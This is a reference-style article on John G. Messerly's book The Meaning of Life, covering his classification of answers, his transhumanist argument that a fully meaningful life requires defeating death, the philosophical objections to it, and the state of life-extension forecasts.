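# John G. Messerly's The Meaning of Life and its transhumanist answer

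## The book and its survey of answers

*The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Transhumanist, and Scientific Perspectives* is a book by the American philosopher John G. Messerly. It summarises the views of about a hundred thinkers on whether human life has a meaning, and groups their answers by type. Messerly then argues that people could live fully meaningful lives only if they could escape death, and that science and technology may eventually make this possible. Transhumanists believe that using technology to overcome ageing and other human limits is possible and desirable.

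Darwin & Hume published the 362-page paperback on 5 February 2013, according to a bookseller's listing, Messerly's *The Meaning of Life* (2013). Some references date the book to 2012, which may be the year of an earlier electronic edition, but 2013 is right for the paperback. Some also end the subtitle with "Approaches", apparently by mistake, since the paperback has "Perspectives", as does the Kindle edition on the Goodreads page *The Meaning of Life*. Salon's author page, *John G. Messerly*, also has "Perspectives" but swaps "Scientific" and "Transhumanist".

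Messerly came to the subject through evolution. His doctoral dissertation at Saint Louis University, *Piaget's Conception of Evolution* (1992), was on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget, best known for his studies of how children learn, thought those studies showed more broadly that organisms organise themselves and in doing so steer their bodies and minds towards greater equilibrium. He saw a similar pattern in the history of science. Messerly found the details of Piaget's biology suspect but accepted his broad conclusion that evolution is an orderly process "whereby mind adapts to reality". Messerly's book on the same theme, *Piaget's conception of evolution* (Rowman & Littlefield, 1996), became a Choice Outstanding Academic Book, according to the Live Forever Club's *John G. Messerly*. He also wrote the chapter on Piaget's biology for Müller, Carpendale and Smith's *The Cambridge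 companion to Piaget* (2009).

Messerly taught at Saint Louis University, Ursuline College, the University of Texas at Austin for many years, and later Seattle University. At Austin he belonged to both the philosophy and computer science departments and taught courses on the ethics of emerging technologies, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies noted in *New Affiliate Scholars* (2014) when it made him an affiliate scholar. The book combines these interests, and its last third moves from philosophers' answers to the defeat of death and then to the evolution of the cosmos.

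### The question and the kinds of answer

A long, unsigned summary by one reader, also titled *The Meaning of Life*, describes the book's chapters and quotes from them. Messerly restated his position in a later essay, "The Meaning of Life in Brief". The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig and his interviewer, Kevin Harris, read much of that essay aloud in a critical Reasonable Faith podcast, *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2015).

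In the essay, Messerly asks what meaning, significance or purpose an individual life has "in the context of all that was, is, or could be". His question combines two topics that philosophers now tend to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, June 2026 version), most recent work concerns meaning *in* life, the significance that one person's life can have, and much less concerns the meaning *of* life, the point of the human species as a whole. Messerly asks about one person's life but measures it against everything there is. Someone who brings up children well or makes a scientific discovery can easily claim meaning in the first sense, but it is harder to show that their life has meaning against all of space and time, so his wording sets a demanding standard for the answers he surveys.

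He sorts the answers as follows. Supernaturalists derive meaning from a god or another supernatural source. Agnostics (in the essay he calls them skeptics) doubt that the question has an answer, or that anyone could know it. Nihilists hold that life has no meaning. Naturalists find meaning in the natural world without a god, and they divide in two: subjectivists think people create meaning by what they care about, while objectivists think some things are worth caring about whatever anyone's attitude to them. The recommendation at Book DNA's *The Meaning of Life* describes the thinkers as philosophers of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with Arthur Schopenhauer the only earlier one. (Leo Tolstoy, a novelist whose *A Confession* dates from the 1880s, turns up in the chapter on death.)

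### Gods, plans and ultimate questions

Messerly's first objection to religious answers is that they may be false. His more interesting objection applies even if they are true. Your parents or your country may have a plan for you, but being part of it doesn't necessarily give your life meaning, and he asks why a god's plan should be different. He puts the same challenge to the view that gods simply radiate meaning. If you cannot be the source of your own meaning, he asks, how can something else be?

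The reader's summary gives the example of discovering that the purpose of life on Earth is to feed a race of bloodthirsty aliens. We would then know what we were for, but nobody's life would seem more meaningful. The purpose would also have to be a good one. But then its goodness seems to be what gives life meaning, and the authority of whoever assigned it seems to add very little. A person who knew of a divine plan would also still have to judge it worth following.

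This is a strong argument against the view that an assigned purpose is enough, but it has less force against other religious views. Some theists hold that objective value itself depends on God. On that view, the critic has no independent standard of goodness to appeal to, and the dispute becomes one about where value comes from. In 1981 Robert Nozick developed another argument, in which a finite thing gets its meaning from its connection with something else that has meaning, which gets its own meaning from a third thing, and the chain can stop only at something unlimited. (Nozick later allowed that it might stop at something valuable that has no meaning of its own.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that many supernaturalists today claim only that God would make *greater* meaning possible. They have given up the stronger claim that meaning requires God, largely because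 the lives of people like Einstein, Mandela and Picasso look meaningful whether or not God exists. Messerly's comparison with parents and countries does little to refute the weaker claim, since a parent's plan may well add something to a life even if it cannot supply everything.

The agnostics think the problem lies in the question itself. Some philosophers think "What does it all mean?" has no answer because, like "Why is speech yellow?", it makes no sense. They argue that to explain why everything exists, we would have to point to something outside everything, and no such thing exists. Paul Edwards pressed this kind of objection to ultimate "why" questions. A. J. Ayer argued in 1947 that any explanation of existence, even a creator, would only tell us more about how things are, not why. For Ayer, the remaining question is how to live, which we answer by deciding what we value.

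Milder versions grant that the question makes sense. Every answer may invite a further "why", without end. Or we may be unable to judge life without knowing where all of it is heading, which we cannot know until it gets there.

Edwards was careful not to take the charge of nonsense too far. In his article in *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, he rejected the idea that a question makes sense only if the person asking knows what an answer would look like. Someone might ask about the meaning of life with no idea what would count as an answer, and recognise one after falling in love for the first time. The charge also applies better to the meaning of the universe than to the meaning of a person's life. The reader's summary lists Edwards and Kai Nielsen among both the agnostics and the subjectivists. This is consistent, because Messerly classifies answers rather than thinkers, and someone can dismiss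 the question about the universe and still think that individual lives have meaning.

Messerly says of all the answers he surveys, including agnosticism, that "None of these answers is entirely satisfactory". Yet he ends up close to the mildest form of agnosticism. His *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015) concludes that we know how life could be ultimately meaningful but do not know whether it is or will be.

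### Nihilism and the absurd

The book defines nihilism broadly. A nihilist need only reject one of three goods that seem to make life worth having, namely meaning, knowledge and values. Messerly reserves "true nihilist" for someone who rejects all three, and few of the people in his chapter do. Schopenhauer thought it would be better if nothing existed, but still asked us to treat our fellow sufferers with patience and mercy. Walter Stace denied objective meaning but thought we could live contentedly and nobly without it. The chapter is really a collection of advice on how to live if the universe has no purpose for us, and the best-known advice comes from Albert Camus and Thomas Nagel.

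Camus and Nagel both thought that life is absurd. For Camus, the absurdity lies in a mismatch between what people demand of the world and what it gives them, and his response was defiance. In *The Absurd*, Nagel (1971) argued that the usual reasons for calling life absurd are bad ones. One such reason is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering. He thought the absurdity comes from a clash within us between two perspectives we cannot help taking on our lives, one from within, where our concerns are serious, and one from far enough away that their seriousness looks arbitrary. According to *Absurd Relations*, it follows for Nagel that if nothing matters from the standpoint of eternity, then that does not matter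 either, and we can live with "irony instead of despair".

*Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a Pomona College course page, asks how this answers the worry that led us to absurdity, and whether we are to stop trying to justify our values. The objection is fair, since Nagel may have removed the grounds for distress without removing the doubt about justification. His point about the million years is harder to dismiss, though, and it is awkward for Messerly, who asks about each life in relation to everything that will ever be.

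Messerly does not accept that life is meaningless. In the later essay he says explicitly that mortal lives can have meaning, though he disputes how much they can have.

### Meaning made and meaning found

Subjectivists hold that things matter only to people, and that meaning enters the world when someone cares about something and acts on it. In the reader's summary, the writer Julian Baggini lists six routes to such meaning, including helping others, becoming successful and enjoying each day. Robert Solomon thought the answer depends on how a person pictures life. Someone who sees life as an adventure will look for risks, and someone who sees it as a joke will look for the humour.

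The standard objection to subjectivism is that people can care about anything. The summary's example is a devoted collector of baseball cards. The Stanford entry gathers others from philosophers, including a man who makes it his project to keep exactly 3,732 hairs on his head and another who perfects long-distance spitting. If caring were enough, these would be meaningful lives. Some subjectivists accept that they are. Others reply that only certain attitudes count, such as desires so central to a person that they make life worth continuing, or that the attitudes of a group count rather than one person's. Objectivists suspect that similar counterexamples will apply to these revised views.

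The objectivists in Messerly's survey argue in different ways, but according to the summary none of them thinks that meaning is entirely independent of human minds. Paul Thagard draws on psychology to argue that the value of love, work and play is more than a matter of taste, because they meet needs that evolution built into our brains. Terry Eagleton observes that nobody invents values alone, because people make their meanings in a world "whose laws they did not invent". Moritz Schlick looked to activities worth doing for their own sake, above all play. These arguments establish less than the term "objectivist" implies. Thagard shows that humans share certain needs, and Eagleton that individuals inherit their values from a culture, but neither fact makes the things that we need or inherit worthwhile in themselves.

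Susan Wolf's theory has been the most influential of this group. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. All these conditions are necessary, so you get no meaning from loving a worthless project or from pursuing a worthy one you don't care about. Wolf wants to distinguish a kind of motive that neither self-interest nor duty explains. Her lectures of the same title give the examples of visiting her brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter's Halloween costume. She does these things out of love for particular people, rather than to be happy or because impartial morality requires it.

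Wolf's theory has two weaknesses. It depends heavily on some things being objectively attractive, but according to the reader's summary, Wolf was less confident about saying which ones are. The requirement of attraction may also be too strict. Several philosophers think that if Mother Teresa had been bored by her charity work and felt no connection with it, her life would still have had some meaning, and that pride in the work would have added more.

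In the book, Messerly finds that most of the objectivists agree that people find meaning by engaging with "the good, the true, and the beautiful". He accepts this answer but writes in the later essay, "Yet this is not enough—because we die". He holds there that death keeps a life from being *fully* meaningful by limiting its quantity. So even a person who loves something that deserves it, as Wolf recommends, does not have a fully meaningful life by his standard.

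### What a survey can establish

The Stanford entry covers much of the same ground, and its boundaries fall in different places.

| Messerly's class | Treatment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
|---|---|
| Supernaturalism | A main section, with God-centred and soul-centred theories, each in an extreme form (no meaning without the spiritual) and a moderate one (less meaning without it) |
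| Agnosticism | No class of its own; what the question means is a preliminary topic |
| Nihilism | A main section, limited to the view that what would make life meaningful cannot obtain for any of us |
| Subjectivism | A branch of naturalism |
| Objectivism | A branch of naturalism, which includes Wolf's "hybrid" view |

A third scheme, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, gives hybrid theories their own category. The schemes also classify individual thinkers differently. Messerly counts Solomon and John Kekes as subjectivists, while the Stanford entry places Solomon among the objectivists and Kekes alongside Wolf. Messerly calls Camus a nihilist. The Stanford entry uses him as an example of someone who shared many believers' supernaturalist account of what would give life meaning but did not believe in God. Messerly's single list doesn't show this agreement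 because it groups answers by their conclusions. The Stanford scheme separates the question of what would make a life meaningful from the question of whether any life meets that condition.

In terms of that distinction, Messerly is close to the moderate soul-centred theorists, who say that a mortal life can have some meaning but an immortal one would have much more. He agrees, but looks to technology rather than a soul for immortality. The Stanford entry leaves room for his view by including the objection that we can imagine an endless life in a purely physical universe.

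A survey like Messerly's can lay out the positions, show where each is weak, and stop a reader from treating the first plausible answer as the only one, but it cannot establish which is true. The number of philosophers who hold a view doesn't settle the question, partly because that number changes. Subjectivism dominated in the middle of the twentieth century and lost ground in the last quarter, when philosophers grew more comfortable arguing for objective values, so a survey from 1955 would have found a different majority. Agreement about the good, the true and the beautiful is also weaker evidence than it seems. Messerly reports it as a conclusion his objectivists reach, but the Stanford entry starts with the same triad, as shorthand for the loving relationships, intellectual work and creativity that nearly everyone already accepts as examples. Theories built to fit those examples will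 agree about them.

"Satisfactory" is also ambiguous. An answer can be unsatisfactory because the argument for it is poor, or because we would rather it were false. Almost nobody would be satisfied by nihilism, but that wouldn't make it false. Messerly's objection to a god's plan is of the first sort. His complaint that death leaves engagement with good things incomplete is of the second sort, unless he can show separately that a meaningful life has to last.

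### Transhumanism

Messerly adds transhumanism to the five classes. In his 2014 Salon essay *Death should be optional*, he describes it as an outgrowth of humanism. Transhumanists agree with humanists that human beings matter and that reason, freedom and tolerance improve the world. They also believe that humans are at an early stage of development and can become more than human by changing themselves. Education and training are the old, low-tech ways of doing this. Biological evolution is slow and blind, and transhumanists want to direct human development with technology.

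If carried far enough, this would produce posthumans, descendants so altered that "human" no longer describes them. Messerly's list of what they might enjoy includes resistance to disease and ageing, control over their own moods, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot reach. He also suggests that dramatic redesign may not be needed, because anyone who stayed healthy and active indefinitely and kept accumulating memories and skills would probably become posthuman eventually.

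## Death, technology and the fully meaningful life

Messerly recommends transhumanism because of what he thinks death does to meaning. He gives the argument most compactly in the later essay that Craig and Harris read aloud for Reasonable Faith, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Death ends the meaning that a person can have.
2. A life that ends can therefore hold only a limited quantity of meaning. It may have *some* meaning, even a great deal, but it cannot be *fully* meaningful.
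3. So a fully meaningful life has to be endless.
4. Endless life is still not enough, because full meaning also requires unlimited goodness.
5. Science and technology might supply both, by defeating death and then enlarging consciousness without limit.

The fourth step is the easiest to accept. Thaddeus Metz (2003), one of the objectivists in Messerly's survey, points out that if living forever were sufficient for meaning, an eternity in hell would be a meaningful life. Metz was discussing a stronger thesis than Messerly's, namely that a mortal life has no meaning at all. Critics dispute the fifth step's assumption that a vastly larger mind would also be a better one.

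According to the reader's summary, the book gives several reasons for the earlier steps. Longer lives are generally more meaningful than shorter ones, since they leave more time to find satisfaction. Death can thwart the projects that give a life its meaning. It also leaves no chance to put things right for someone who concludes near the end that they have lived badly. In the later essay Messerly adds that we know "in our bones" that death is not for the better, "as the wailing at funerals reveals".

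The point about projects doesn't apply to everything we do. Richard Pettigrew, in *Does Death Rob Our Lives of Meaning?*, agrees that some activities get their worth from what they lead to. If you make a birthday card to amuse a friend and drop it down a drain on the way to the party, making it had no value. But people value other activities for themselves, and a later interruption doesn't take that value away. Messerly's remaining reasons are good reasons to want more life than we get, but that needn't mean eternity. Someone trying to repair a marriage, for example, might need only another decade.

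### From longer to endless

Messerly relies partly on a definition to get from "longer is better" to "endless is required". If "fully meaningful" means having unlimited meaning, no mortal life qualifies, just as no finite number is infinite. This leaves open why anyone should judge a life by that standard. The thesis *Mortality and Meaningfulness* proposes a different standard that a mortal might meet, on which a life is ideally meaningful if it has *sufficient* purpose, significance and coherence.

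Messerly sometimes makes a weaker claim. In April 2026 he reprinted *The Arrow and the Leap*, an essay by the neuroscientist W. Alex Foxworthy (2026), with his own comments in brackets. Foxworthy writes that dying does not make a life meaningless, and Messerly comments that a longer life is "potentially more meaningful than a shorter one". This is much easier to defend, but it doesn't establish a need for immortality.

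An example shows how far apart the two claims are. (It is this reference's own and does not come from Messerly.) Suppose that the first year of a life adds 1 unit of meaning and that each later year adds 1% less than the year before. An endless life then totals

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 units,

and a life of *n* years totals 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). Eighty years give about 55 units, and 500 years give more than 99. Every extra year makes the life more meaningful, so longer is always better, yet nobody ever gets past 100. If "full" meaning is the most that anyone could have, then only an endless life has it, but nearly everything that the endless life adds comes in the first few centuries. If "full" means unlimited, the immortal doesn't have it either.

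Messerly therefore has to assume that the meaning added each year doesn't shrink too quickly. If the first year added one unit, the second half a unit, the third a third of a unit, and so on, the total would still eventually pass any limit, but it would reach only about 5 units after 80 years and 14 after a million. He also has to assume that we can add up the meaning of separate years, that the later years don't spoil the earlier ones, and that the person who lives the later years is still the same person.

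Messerly's best evidence is in the Salon essay, where he argues that wisdom takes time and that we glimpse a maturity the young don't have in Beethoven's last quartets and the late work of Sophocles, Bertrand Russell and George Bernard Shaw. He imagines Newton, Shakespeare or Lincoln enriching the world for centuries. The late works are evidence against a steady 1% decline, at least for some people over their first eighty or ninety years, but they are little evidence about the eight-thousandth year. Beethoven also reached this maturity fairly quickly, since he died at 56. Messerly could reply that technology will keep enlarging our minds, so that a later year might hold more than an earlier one. But then he needs the technological forecast to show both that endless life is possible and that it would be worth having.

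### Epicurus and Williams

Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies. He argued that death is absent while we exist, and that "when death is present we no longer exist" (translation quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?*, 2020). His argument concerns being dead, so it does not rule out fearing a painful process of dying. The usual reply, called deprivationism, is that death is bad because we miss the good things we would have had by living. Daniel Rubio (2021) thinks that deprivationism and its main rivals all fail.

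The book's chapter on death covers this debate and includes Stephen Rosenbaum, who defended Epicurus in a 1986 article. NewEpicurean's *How To Be Dead And Not Care* excerpts that article at length. According to the reader's summary, Epicurus did not persuade Messerly. On his blog in February 2026, Messerly quoted the philosopher James Rachels, who faced his own death by listing what he would miss, including his grandchildren's children and music not yet written. Rachels concluded that Epicurus's argument was "beside the point".

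As far as Messerly's argument goes, Rachels was right. Messerly needs to claim only that a longer life can contain more meaning than a shorter one, and one can accept that and still agree with Epicurus that the dead suffer no harm. A writer at Biostasis similarly argues, in defense of people who want to extend life, that you can prefer living to dying without believing that death is bad for you. Epicurus's view is a stronger objection to the appeal to funerals, since the mourners may be wailing over their own loss.

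Bernard Williams's objection is more serious. In a 1973 essay, he discussed a character from a Karel Čapek play, a 342-year-old woman kept alive by an elixir, who has become bored and indifferent to everything. Williams thought that certain desires, which he called categorical, give us our reasons to go on living. The Prindle Institute explains his worry that an immortal would eventually exhaust these desires. She might acquire new ones, but someone whose deepest desires had all changed might no longer be the person who had wanted to live forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death, Williams thought that we can't both remain who we are now and stay meaningfully attached to life forever. He still regarded a premature death as a misfortune.

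Nagel took the other side, holding that death is always an evil because more life always gives access to more good things. But his argument is conditional in a passage that Jeff Noonan quotes in *The Life-Value of Death*, where Nagel says that *if* there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, then perhaps "a bad end is in store for all of us". Williams thinks there is a limit. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, keeps Williams's framework but thinks he misidentified the danger by concentrating on desires rather than on what people value. For Mitchell-Yellin, the greater threat to immortals is that the world will change until what they value is no longer available. A person devoted to a language, for instance, might outlive everyone else who speaks it.

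The reader's summary does not list Williams among the thinkers in the book's chapter on death. The reader also notes that the book leaves out a related view, that things matter to us because life is finite and fragile. If Williams is missing, the omission is serious, because he attacks the assumption that later years keep adding meaning.

Messerly has a partial reply to Williams. He says in Salon that people should be free to end their lives even after death becomes optional, so a bored immortal could choose to die. This makes the immortality Williams describes much less horrifying, but it doesn't save the argument about full meaning. A life that someone ends after 5,000 years is still finite, so by Messerly's standard it was never fully meaningful. If everyone would eventually choose to die, nobody would ever have a fully meaningful life.

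### The technologies and the forecasts

Messerly writes in the same essay that, as a non-scientist, he isn't qualified to judge what science can and cannot do. He says only that plausible scenarios for overcoming death have now appeared, involving some combination of genetic engineering, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). A pill might stop or reverse ageing. Or doctors might transfer your consciousness, as you neared death, to a younger cloned body, a robotic body or a virtual world.

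One of Messerly's main sources is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google. The BMJ summarises the forecast associated with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as saying that by 2045 machines will far exceed human abilities and people who merge with them will escape death. In a passage that Black Gate quotes, Kurzweil expects biotechnology and nanotechnology to eliminate "virtually all medical causes of death". He also wrote health guides with the physician Terry Grossman. The New York Review of Books reports their idea that readers who keep up with medical advances can "live long enough to live forever". Scientific American gives their date for this as 2030 and describes a programme of 250 supplements a day.

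Neither date has arrived, but the deadline for an older forecast has passed. In the 1990s, after biologists found that a single gene mutation doubled the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, the researchers Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov wrote predictions on a bar napkin. Lithgow thought that mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought that they would more than double. Tad Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, reports that Melov later said the horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer". More than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in people, and arresting one feature of ageing often accelerates another. The drug rapamycin, for example, inhibits worn-out cells that cause inflammation, but the body needs some of those cells to block tumours.

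In 2025 the field was pursuing more modest goals than Kurzweil's. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had set up a prize of up to $81 million for a treatment that, by 2030, makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. Many of the clinicians Friend spoke to seemed sceptical. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, cited a paper concluding that people are already close to a biological limit. Optimists reply that artificial intelligence will speed up progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that it could double the human lifespan in five to ten years, which would be extraordinary but would still leave everyone with a finite life.

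In March 2026, after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Messerly wondered on his blog whether his earlier optimism about AI had been misplaced. He wrote that he had been an ardent transhumanist and to some extent still was.

Even complete success against ageing would not end death. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, quoted in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, imagined a future in which medicine had greatly extended life but people still died from extraordinary accidents or a slow wearing out. Scientific American's *Immortality* lists accidents, homicide and suicide among the causes of death that would remain if medicine removed every age-related cause now written on death certificates. Suppose people who never aged had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year. They would live for 2,000 years on average, but only about one in 150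 would reach 10,000, and all of them would die eventually. A person would have a chance of living forever only if the yearly risk fell so fast that the risks of all future years added up to a finite total. Messerly needs the risks to shrink this fast while the yearly gains in meaning do not.

Mind transfer might help here, since someone with backup copies could survive an accident. It is disputed whether the copy would be the same person. One way round this problem, described in Messerly's March 2026 post on Derek Parfit, is Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the continuation of your mental life, even if the resulting person isn't strictly you. No number of copies would help if the universe ran out of usable energy, as Craig objects.

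### "Death should be optional"

In the 2014 Salon essay, Messerly mostly leaves feasibility aside and asks whether we should want to defeat death. The essay shares at least one sentence with the book, which says that defeating death "completely obliterates" most of the worldviews that have supported people for millennia. The essay is slightly more polite, calling opponents of earthly immortality "defenders of death" where the book calls them "deathists".

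Messerly thinks that if a pill against ageing reaches the pharmacy, people should be free to take it, and those who would rather die in the hope of paradise should be free to do that. His case for public funding is weaker. He says that societies spend vast sums on entertainment and that scientific research would be a better investment. He also argues that once the treatments work, almost everyone will want them and the debate will be moot. But governments could also spend the money on vaccines or clean water, and comparing research with entertainment doesn't help to rank life extension against those. We also can't work out how much to spend from the popularity of a finished treatment while nobody knows whether the research will succeed.

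Messerly then argues against three opponents. Leon Kass, who chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, considers mortality a blessing in disguise and fears that biotechnology will become a substitute for virtue. Messerly points out that Kass also opposed in vitro fertilisation, and that the dire consequences he predicted never came. This is a fair criticism of Kass's record of predictions, but it doesn't settle whether a finite life is better.

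Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, worries that radical inequality between people with and without access to the technologies would undermine liberal democracy. Messerly replies in a parenthesis that there is already plenty of inequality. That isn't much of an answer, since inequality could get worse. According to Friend, the richest Americans already live a dozen years longer than the poorest, and a longevity clinic that Diamandis co-founded charges $21,500 a year. The Prindle Institute also asks whether humanity wants Vladimir Putin or Kim Jong Un around forever. Fukuyama also thinks we know too little about the consequences to redesign human nature. Messerly concedes more to this objection, admitting that the technologies that may make us immortal also bring robotic police and unmanned planes, but he sees no risk-free course, including leaving things as they are.

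The third opponent, the writer Bill McKibben, says he would not trade fragrant leaves, cool breezes and autumn colours for a godlike existence. He accepts that the world has pain and cruelty, but he says it is "enough". Messerly asks why we should treat human nature as sacred when it has produced so much slaughter. But McKibben doesn't have to think it sacred. He says that a human life can satisfy him, and the cruelty of history doesn't show that he is wrong. His "enough" also directly challenges the idea that full meaning has to be unlimited.

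Messerly does better against the claim that death is good because it is natural. Some natural things are bad, and for most of history, he says, it was natural to die before thirty. Deaths in infancy pulled the averages down, and many adults lived well past thirty, but few people would want to return to those death rates. He thinks that accepting death made sense while it was inevitable but now gets in the way of ending it.

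Nick Bostrom, whom the book's chapter on death also covers, made much the same point with a story in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002). A giant dragon tyrannises the planet and eats enormous numbers of people every day. People decide it is invincible and, according to a summary by a blogger who writes as Socrates (2013), come up with teachings that they ought to embrace it. The story works well against anyone who praises death only because they can't avoid it. It has less force against Williams, who thought endless life would be bad even if we could have it. Someone could also want to kill the dragon without wanting to live forever.

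Messerly also questions his opponents' motives. He says many arguments against immortality come from people who profit from death, such as churches that would lose business if someone else offered actual immortality. Others, he says, have built their worldview around dying and an afterlife, and he quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce on how tenaciously people cling to their beliefs. These motives may explain why some people oppose life extension, but pointing them out doesn't answer their arguments. The explanation also fits the three opponents he names rather badly, since he offers no evidence that any of them makes money from death, and McKibben's case, as he presents it, doesn't depend on an afterlife. Supporters of life extension are open to the same suspicion. Joel Huizenga, whose start-up is developing a drink to reverse the ageing of cells, told Friend, "We don't work in mice.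 We work in billionaires." Companies like his have an obvious interest in people wanting to live forever, but that interest doesn't refute Messerly.

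## Cosmic evolution and the purpose of life

The last part of the book moves from individual lives to cosmic evolution, the single history of the universe's development from matter to life, mind and culture. For most of that history, as far as anyone knows, nothing was alive. Then matter produced life, life produced minds, and minds found some things meaningful. If the universe has become more meaningful so far, perhaps it will continue to, and perhaps people alive now get meaning from being part of the process. According to the publisher's description, *The Meaning of Life* sets its question against "cosmic evolution and deep time" and ends with an answer.

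This line of thought combines a historical claim that complexity, consciousness and meaning have emerged, a forecast that they will keep increasing, and a value claim that being part of the increase gives a present life meaning. Someone can accept the history but reject the forecast, or accept both and still doubt that they give anybody's life meaning.

### What has emerged

Astronomy, geology and biology strongly support the history of cosmic evolution, and Messerly accepts it. In his 2015 essay he says this evolution shows that consciousness, beauty and meaning have emerged. Subjectivists and objectivists can both accept this, since nobody could find anything meaningful before there were minds. But minds brought pain as well as pleasure, so a universe with more consciousness isn't necessarily a better one.

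Showing that history has a direction is also harder than showing that new things have appeared. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so random variation could at first only make it more complex. The most complex organisms would then grow more complex over time even if nothing favoured complexity. Arguing from our own case is a further problem, because any creatures who ask about the history of the universe will find that it led to creatures who can ask, however unlikely that was.

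The reader's summary, *The Meaning of Life*, lists the historian Will Durant, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the science writer Michael Shermer among those the book discusses on whether evolution and progress make the cosmos meaningful. It doesn't report what Messerly takes from each of them, but their other work suggests what evidence they could offer. In their 1968 essay *Is Progress Real?*, Will and Ariel Durant concede that human nature has not changed substantially in historic times, but they find progress in the growing heritage of knowledge and culture that each generation passes on. Writing about Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, published after Messerly's book, Shermer highlights Pinker's point that entropy gives things more ways to go badly than well, and that improvement comes from people applying reason and science to their problems.

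This is evidence for human progress, but it doesn't support the cosmic argument much. If people have made life better over a few centuries by working against a physical tendency towards disorder, that hardly shows that the universe itself tends to improve. It suggests that progress could stop if people stopped working at it.

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had a much grander view, in which evolution was heading towards a final unity of minds. The reader's summary does not list him, though one of Messerly's correspondents recommended his vision. Julian Huxley, who helped build modern evolutionary theory, wrote an admiring foreword to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's main book. In *Re-introducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, Wilson (2023) says that evolutionary scientists have since almost totally forgotten Teilhard, and argues that he anticipated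 ideas from the late twentieth century. Even if Wilson is right, a good account of how evolution has worked doesn't establish where it will end.

### Whether it will continue, and why that would matter

To support the forecast, someone would need to identify what caused the past increase and show that it will keep operating, which Messerly doesn't try to do. He says that the emergence of meaning does not imply that a more meaningful reality "will necessarily unfold", because science and technology might bring utopia, dystopia or our destruction. He calls this "reason enough to be skeptical" about cosmic evolution as a source of meaning. In an earlier paper he went further, concluding that there are good reasons to doubt that a more meaningful reality is unfolding at all. The two positions differ because an outcome can lack a guarantee and still be likely. Messerly doesn't say how likely he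 thinks this one is.

Astronomy can't settle the claim about value, and Messerly's own objection to religious answers also applies to it. If being part of a god's plan, or your country's, doesn't necessarily give your life meaning, it is unclear why being part of a cosmic trend should, especially since a god, unlike a trend, might have a good reason for the plan.

Some philosophers think the universe has something like a purpose. *Cosmic Purpose, Creation and Individual Meaning* describes how Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), and later Philip Goff leaned towards adding teleological laws to those of physics and biology. Such laws would favour the development of life, consciousness and reason. But a critic quoted there questions Goff's further claim that a cosmic purpose would give individual lives more meaning. A University of Liverpool essayist has a similar doubt, and even if God visited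 to reveal the purpose of existence, would still ask why *that* should be the purpose.

A better argument would leave out the trend. A nurse who helps end an epidemic does something meaningful because ending it is good and she contributed, whether or not she is part of a downward trend in infections. Similarly, if a future full of love and knowledge would be good, helping to bring it about could give a life meaning even if the universe wasn't already heading there. Messerly's account of life's purpose mostly fits this argument.

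### The purpose Messerly proposes

Messerly thinks that the possibility of infinitely long, good and meaningful lives brings our purpose into focus. It is "to diminish and, if possible, abolish all constraints on our being", whether intellectual, psychological, physical or moral, and to remake the external world so that it helps meaning to emerge. People should increase the quantity and quality of knowledge, love, joy, pleasure, beauty, goodness and meaning, and reduce their opposites. (Craig objects that Messerly merely asserts this purpose.)

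Messerly presumably uses "moral constraints" to mean limits on how good we are able to be, such as selfishness or a lack of sympathy. The phrase could also cover a rule against torture, but he clearly doesn't want to abolish that, since he wants more goodness in the world. Some of his aims could conflict. For example, a drug that abolished grief would remove a psychological constraint, but it might also change what it is to love someone.

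Messerly asks fairly ordinary things of people now. They should be better thinkers, friends, lovers, artists and parents, care for the planet, and promote "the flourishing of all being". He admits that people disagree about what this involves and how to put it into practice. He expects the way forward to become clearer as we become wiser and more virtuous, which doesn't help much with today's disagreements.

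None of this advice depends on cosmic evolution. Someone who expects the universe to end cold and empty has just as much reason to be a good parent. The cosmic story adds the thought, which may well be inspiring, that small efforts might accumulate into something enormous, so Messerly calls us "protagonists of the cosmic evolutionary epic".

### A conditional answer

Messerly says that knowing our purpose doesn't make our lives fully meaningful, because life won't have been fully meaningful if we collectively fail to achieve that purpose. His answer, which he calls tentative, is that "we know how life could be ultimately meaningful" but do not know whether it is or will be.

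If humanity achieves its purpose in the far future, a fully meaningful reality results, and "somehow we are a part" of it, then Messerly thinks every life, including ours, will turn out to have been "deeply meaningful". So a distant event could settle how meaningful a life was long after it ended. This has ordinary parallels, such as a scientist's neglected experiment that turns out, a century after her death, to have founded a new field.

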